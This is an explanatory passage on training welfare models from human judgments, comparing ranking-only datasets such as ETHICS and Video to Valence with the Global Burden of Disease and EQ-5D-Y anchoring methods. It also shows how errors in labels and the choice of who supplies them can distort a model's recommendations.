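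Even a perfect correction ensures only that two people mean the same thing by a mark of 80. Whether the state they describe is equally good for both depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons are hardest to justify if welfare consists of feelings, which only the person having them can observe. They are easier to justify if welfare consists of things others can check, such as being able to walk or having enough to eat.

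## Training a welfare model on magnitude data

A welfare model learns from human judgments to estimate how good outcomes are for the people affected. Researchers have trained such models since at least 2020, mostly on plain comparisons, from which they have to infer the sizes of the differences. Health economists face a similar problem when they value hundreds of illnesses, and they combine many plain comparisons with a few questions about magnitude.

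### Models trained on rankings

An early example is the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to write pairs of short scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they were for the person involved. In one pair, biting into a sour apple ranks above eating a laundry detergent pod. The workers answered for a typical person from the United States. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers discarded those that workers substantially disagreed on. The dataset has about 23,000 pairs.

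The model scores each scenario and is trained with the same logistic loss as ordinary reward models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) treats the task as preference modelling and reports that models trained on comparisons did significantly better on this task than models trained by imitation.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose not to ask for numbers, partly because a coarse scale would not separate similar scenarios and partly because utilities have no natural zero or unit. The second reason does not justify leaving out magnitudes, because an interval scale has no natural zero or unit either. Since the model learns only from rankings, the penalty and the network determine the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

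One of their models gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2 and winning $101,101 only 11.5. It also scored pulling a lever, which would save three people but kill one, 3.3 points higher than not pulling it. If these gaps measured welfare, the extra $1,101 would do more harm than pulling the lever does good. The model also scored the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. Better models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the workers wrote pairs of similar scenarios, so the data contain little information about how money compares with lives, and high accuracy on those pairs would not show that the model had the proportions right.

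*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applied the same penalty to video. Its dataset, Video to Valence, has 26,670 silent clips averaging 14 seconds. Up to nine workers compared each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs where at least eight agreed on which clip was more pleasant. Workers could call a clip strongly or slightly more pleasant, but training used only the choice of clip, not its strength. The best model ordered 86.7% of test pairs correctly, but only 44.6% of longer lists. Mazeika and colleagues discourage deploying models based on the data, because the workers may not represent other cultures.

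Keeping only near-unanimous pairs makes the rankings more reliable but removes most of the information about how far apart the options are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 8-to-1 split implies a difference of about 2.1 between the options' log-scale scores, while a 5-to-4 split implies only 0.2. The dataset contains no 5-to-4 pairs, and training treats 8-to-1 and unanimous pairs the same.

More recent studies use large language models. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) found that the models rate emotional material much as people do. Ratings contain magnitudes, but a model that reproduces them closely will also reproduce people's habits in using the scale. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes how Ren and colleagues fitted utility functions that year to language models' own choices, but they were studying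 the models' wellbeing, not people's.

### Many comparisons and a few anchors

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people around the world lose to each disease and injury. It counts a year of life lost as 1, and a year of illness as a disability weight between 0 (no loss of health) and 1 (a loss equivalent to death). This scale runs in the opposite direction to health-state values.

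*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) estimated weights for 220 health states for the 2010 edition. The researchers surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Participants read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier, giving 379,492 answers in total.

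They analysed the answers with a probit model, which resembles Bradley–Terry but uses a bell curve instead of the logistic formula. If state i has a severity score of sᵢ, then

P(i seems healthier than j) = Φ(sⱼ − sᵢ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. When two states differ by 1 point, the model predicts that 84% of people will call the milder one healthier. At 2 points, it predicts 98%. The model thus uses agreement between people as a measure of distance, and the zero and unit of the scores are arbitrary.

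To put the scores on the scale from 0 to 1, the researchers asked some of the web participants about 30 of the states in a different way. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, describe these population health equivalence questions, which they reused in Europe. One health programme prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly. Another prevented N people from getting an illness that is not fatal but lasts for life, where N was 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000. Participants chose the programme with the greater overall benefit. If the two are equally good, and w is the weight of the non-fatal illness, then

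1,000 × 1 = N × w

so w = 1,000 / N. Indifference at 2,000 people implies a weight of 0.5, and indifference at 10,000 implies 0.1. Each question offers only one value of N, so researchers estimate the point of indifference from the shares of people who choose each programme.

Salomon and colleagues then fitted a straight line between the severity scores and the log-odds of these anchor weights:

s = a + b × ln(w / (1 − w))

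They used the line to convert every score into a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^−((s − a) / b))

In a last step they averaged over the variation between surveys, which moves the weights somewhat towards 0.5.

The anchor answers determine only a and b, but every weight depends on both. In the table, four states are spaced one point apart, and the most severe has a weight of 0.50. The two right-hand columns differ only in the anchor for the state with a score of 0.

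| Severity score | Weight if the anchor at 0 is 0.10 | Weight if the anchor at 0 is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Changing one anchor makes the mildest state more than four times as bad, even though the comparisons stay the same. The use of log-odds also makes the steps between weights unequal, although the steps between scores are equal. Salomon and colleagues chose log-odds because earlier studies suggested that disability weights follow such a pattern.

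### Criticisms of the disability weights

The anchor questions are the weakest part of the design. If an illness has a weight of 0.3, preventing 1,500 cases is worth as much as preventing 450 deaths, which is fewer than the 1,000 the first programme prevents. Preventing 10,000 cases is worth as much as preventing 3,000 deaths, so most people should change their answer between the smallest and largest N. When Haagsma and colleagues surveyed 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, the larger number raised the share choosing the second programme by only 12 percentage points among the least educated participants and 19 among the most educated. The answers also varied little with the severity of the illness.

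*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) therefore added the new comparisons to the old ones but kept the 2010 anchors. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* takes its scale from the 2013 weights. The 2021 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study still used weights from these surveys, according to *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*. Much of this work thus depends on anchor answers from a single web survey, in which 93% of participants had higher education. *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* (Charalampous, Polinder and colleagues, 2022) lists two studies in which the general public's answers to such questions were too poor to use.

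The largest N offered in any question was also too small to test the weights for mild illnesses. It corresponds to a weight of 0.1, but 58 of the 220 weights in the 2010 edition were below 0.05. These values depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

Weights also depend heavily on how outcomes are described. For the 2013 edition, the researchers revised the description of complete hearing loss to mention difficulties communicating and relating to other people, and its weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. The weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after they mentioned incontinence. A welfare model that reads descriptions of outcomes would have the same weakness, since it can respond only to consequences that the text mentions or the model infers.

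Salomon and colleagues emphasised in 2012 that people in very different countries gave similar answers. Each survey's scores had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled scores, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. This is good evidence that people broadly agree on which states are less healthy and on the rough spacing of the scores. But correlation does not depend on the unit, and the household surveys did not include the anchor questions. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether people in different countries weigh illness against death in the same way.

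The weights also measure loss of health rather than loss of welfare, by design. Salomon and colleagues point out that the same loss of health can reduce welfare more in a society without disability insurance. The weight for infertility fell from 0.18 in an earlier edition to about 0.01, and the weight for blindness from 0.60 to 0.20. Salomon and colleagues suggest that asking about health may partly explain the change for blindness. A woman who badly wants children could reasonably agree that infertility hardly affects her health and still think it one of the worst things that has happened to her. Someone training a welfare model could copy the design of these surveys but would need to ask a different question.

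### Anchoring with time trade-offs

Researchers use another kind of anchor for the EQ-5D-Y, the version of the EQ-5D questionnaire for children and adolescents. Adults make many choices between pairs of health states for an imagined ten-year-old. A smaller group values a few states by time trade-off to fix the scale.

A simple way to combine the two sets of answers uses only the worst state as an anchor. Let d be a state's distance from full health in the model of the choices, let D be the distance for the worst state, and let v be the worst state's time trade-off value. Then

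value = 1 − (1 − v) × d / D

If v, the value of the worst state, is −0.20, a state 40% of the way from full health to the worst state has a value of 1 − 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.52. If v is −0.50, the same state has a value of 0.40. An error in v therefore affects every state in proportion to its distance from full health. With more anchors, a researcher can also check whether the relationship is a straight line.

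Anchors can be much less reliable for individuals than for groups. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* describes a survey that builds a separate set of values for each person. Participants said whether they would prefer being dead or being in the worst state, and about 83% gave the same answer when they repeated the survey. The average of the factor that anchored each person's scale was fairly stable, at −0.09 the first time and −0.14 the second. But individuals' two anchoring factors scored only 0.12 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, so a person's first anchor barely predicted the second. A welfare model that learns from averages could use such data, but a model meant to represent each user could not rely on them.

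### What a few numerical answers can guarantee

Voting theorists have studied how much a planner gains by asking people a few numerical questions in addition to their rankings. Rankings alone can lead to a very poor choice when a few people have far more at stake than the rest.

Now suppose the planner asks each person for one number, the utility of her favourite option, and everyone answers accurately in the same unit. Let T be the sum of these numbers. No option can have a total utility above T, because nobody gets more from any option than from her favourite. The planner adds up the numbers reported for each option and chooses the option with the largest sum. If there are m options, that sum is at least T / m. If no utility is negative, the chosen option's total utility is also at least T / m, which with five options is at least a fifth of the best possible total.

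That guarantee is modest, but rankings give no guarantee when the size of utilities has no limit. Ge and colleagues cite Amanatidis and colleagues (2021) and Ebadian and Shah (2025), who show that even a few bits of cardinal information can reduce the worst-case loss in an election with one winner. Ge and colleagues study "strong" and "weak" preferences instead of numerical utilities because, they say, people find it hard to report utilities as numbers.

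These theorems support the health economists' practice of asking mostly easy questions and only a few about magnitudes. They don't show that the numerical answers will be accurate or share a unit.

### How errors in labels change decisions

A model that fits its labels well also learns any consistent error in them. Whether this matters depends on the form of the error. Suppose option A gives Ana one improvement that is truly worth 9, and option B gives Ben two improvements that are truly worth 4 each. The model adds up the values of the improvements in each option and recommends the option with the higher total.

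| Error in the labels | Total for A | Total for B | Recommended option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 | A |
| Everyone's labels are twice the true value | 18 | 8 + 8 = 16 | A |
| Everyone's labels are the square root of the true value | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | B |
| Ana's labels are half the true value | 4.5 | 4 + 4 = 8 | B |

Doubling every label is harmless here because it doubles both totals. But it can affect chatbot training if developers penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting model. Doubling the rewards then has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the chatbot changes more than the developers intended, even though the rewards still rank the options correctly.

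The square root reverses the decision, but Ana's improvement is still larger than either of Ben's, so the model would score perfectly on a test of pairwise accuracy. Real answers can be compressed in a similar way, as when people offer only slightly more money for a much larger benefit. A researcher could detect the distortion by asking one person to compare one large improvement with two smaller ones. Whitfill and Slocum ran a test of this kind with pairs of chatbots that differed on three prompts.

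No such test would show that Ana's labels are too small. She halves all of them, so they are consistent with one another, and the model would recommend the right option whenever only her interests were involved. If the training data doesn't identify who supplied each label, the model will tend to give high scores to whatever matters to people who use large numbers.

A model can score different groups on unequal scales even if the labels are perfect. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports that language models predict well-being better in some places than in others. When a model has little useful information about people, it minimizes its expected error by predicting values close to the average. If that happens for people in one country, the model will underestimate how much their well-being varies, and a policy that helps them may seem to do less good than it does.

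Random errors cancel out in a large dataset only if they average to zero on the scale used for training. For example, if people's errors are symmetrical in the log-odds of a disability weight, they are not symmetrical in the weight itself.

### Whether a strong preference indicates a large gain in welfare

People often have to judge states they have never experienced, so even the true strength of their preferences, which has been the target so far, may be the wrong thing to measure. The ETHICS workers imagined how a scenario would feel to someone else, while the workers in Video to Valence had just watched the clips they compared. Asking people about their own recent experience avoids some guesswork, but it works only for outcomes they have already experienced.

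Health economists disagree about whether patients or the public should value an illness. As Salomon and colleagues explained in 2012, patients know their own condition best, but they may have adapted to a chronic illness and so underestimate how much health they have lost. The public has to imagine the illness from a description. Whether adaptation biases a patient's answer depends on what welfare consists of. A patient who has become content again has regained some welfare if welfare consists of feeling good, but her contentment may hide a loss if welfare includes being able to walk or work.

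The evidence on how far patients and the public differ in valuing health states is mixed. *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?* (Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues, 2011) cites several studies in which patients valued their own condition more highly than the public did, but also a meta-analysis that found no systematic difference. In the study itself, 48 people with cancer, 27 with rheumatoid arthritis and 212 members of the Dutch public valued the same 17 states. The groups largely agreed when they ranked the states or placed them on a visual analogue scale, but in time trade-offs the patients gave higher values to almost every state.

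Krabbe and colleagues conclude that patients and the public judge health similarly when the method has a sound basis in measurement theory. But the ratings could make the two groups look more alike than they are, because everyone placed the same set of states on the same line, along with dead and full health, and people tend to spread their marks over a line in similar ways. The time trade-offs could also exaggerate the difference. The patients were about 20 years older than the public on average, and older people may feel differently about giving up some of their next ten years, whatever they think of the illness. A developer who trained one welfare model on the ratings and another on the time trade-offs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it matters who supplies the labels.

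*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that the answer a chatbot user wants to hear is often not the one that serves her best in the long term. It proposes that companies offer an optional mode trained on later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards the user's goals. These outcomes would reflect welfare more closely than an immediate rating, but they would take longer to observe and depend on much besides the chatbot. Developers would also still need to ask users how much they regret something, because regret has to be self-reported.

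Measuring preference strength more accurately can make a welfare model worse when people prefer something that is bad for them. Suppose a man asks whether to see a doctor about a lump, and one answer reassures him while the other urges him to make an appointment. If he slightly prefers the reassurance, a model trained on magnitudes will learn little from his choice. If he is frightened and strongly prefers it, the model will give his choice more weight, even though the reassurance may be just as bad for him.
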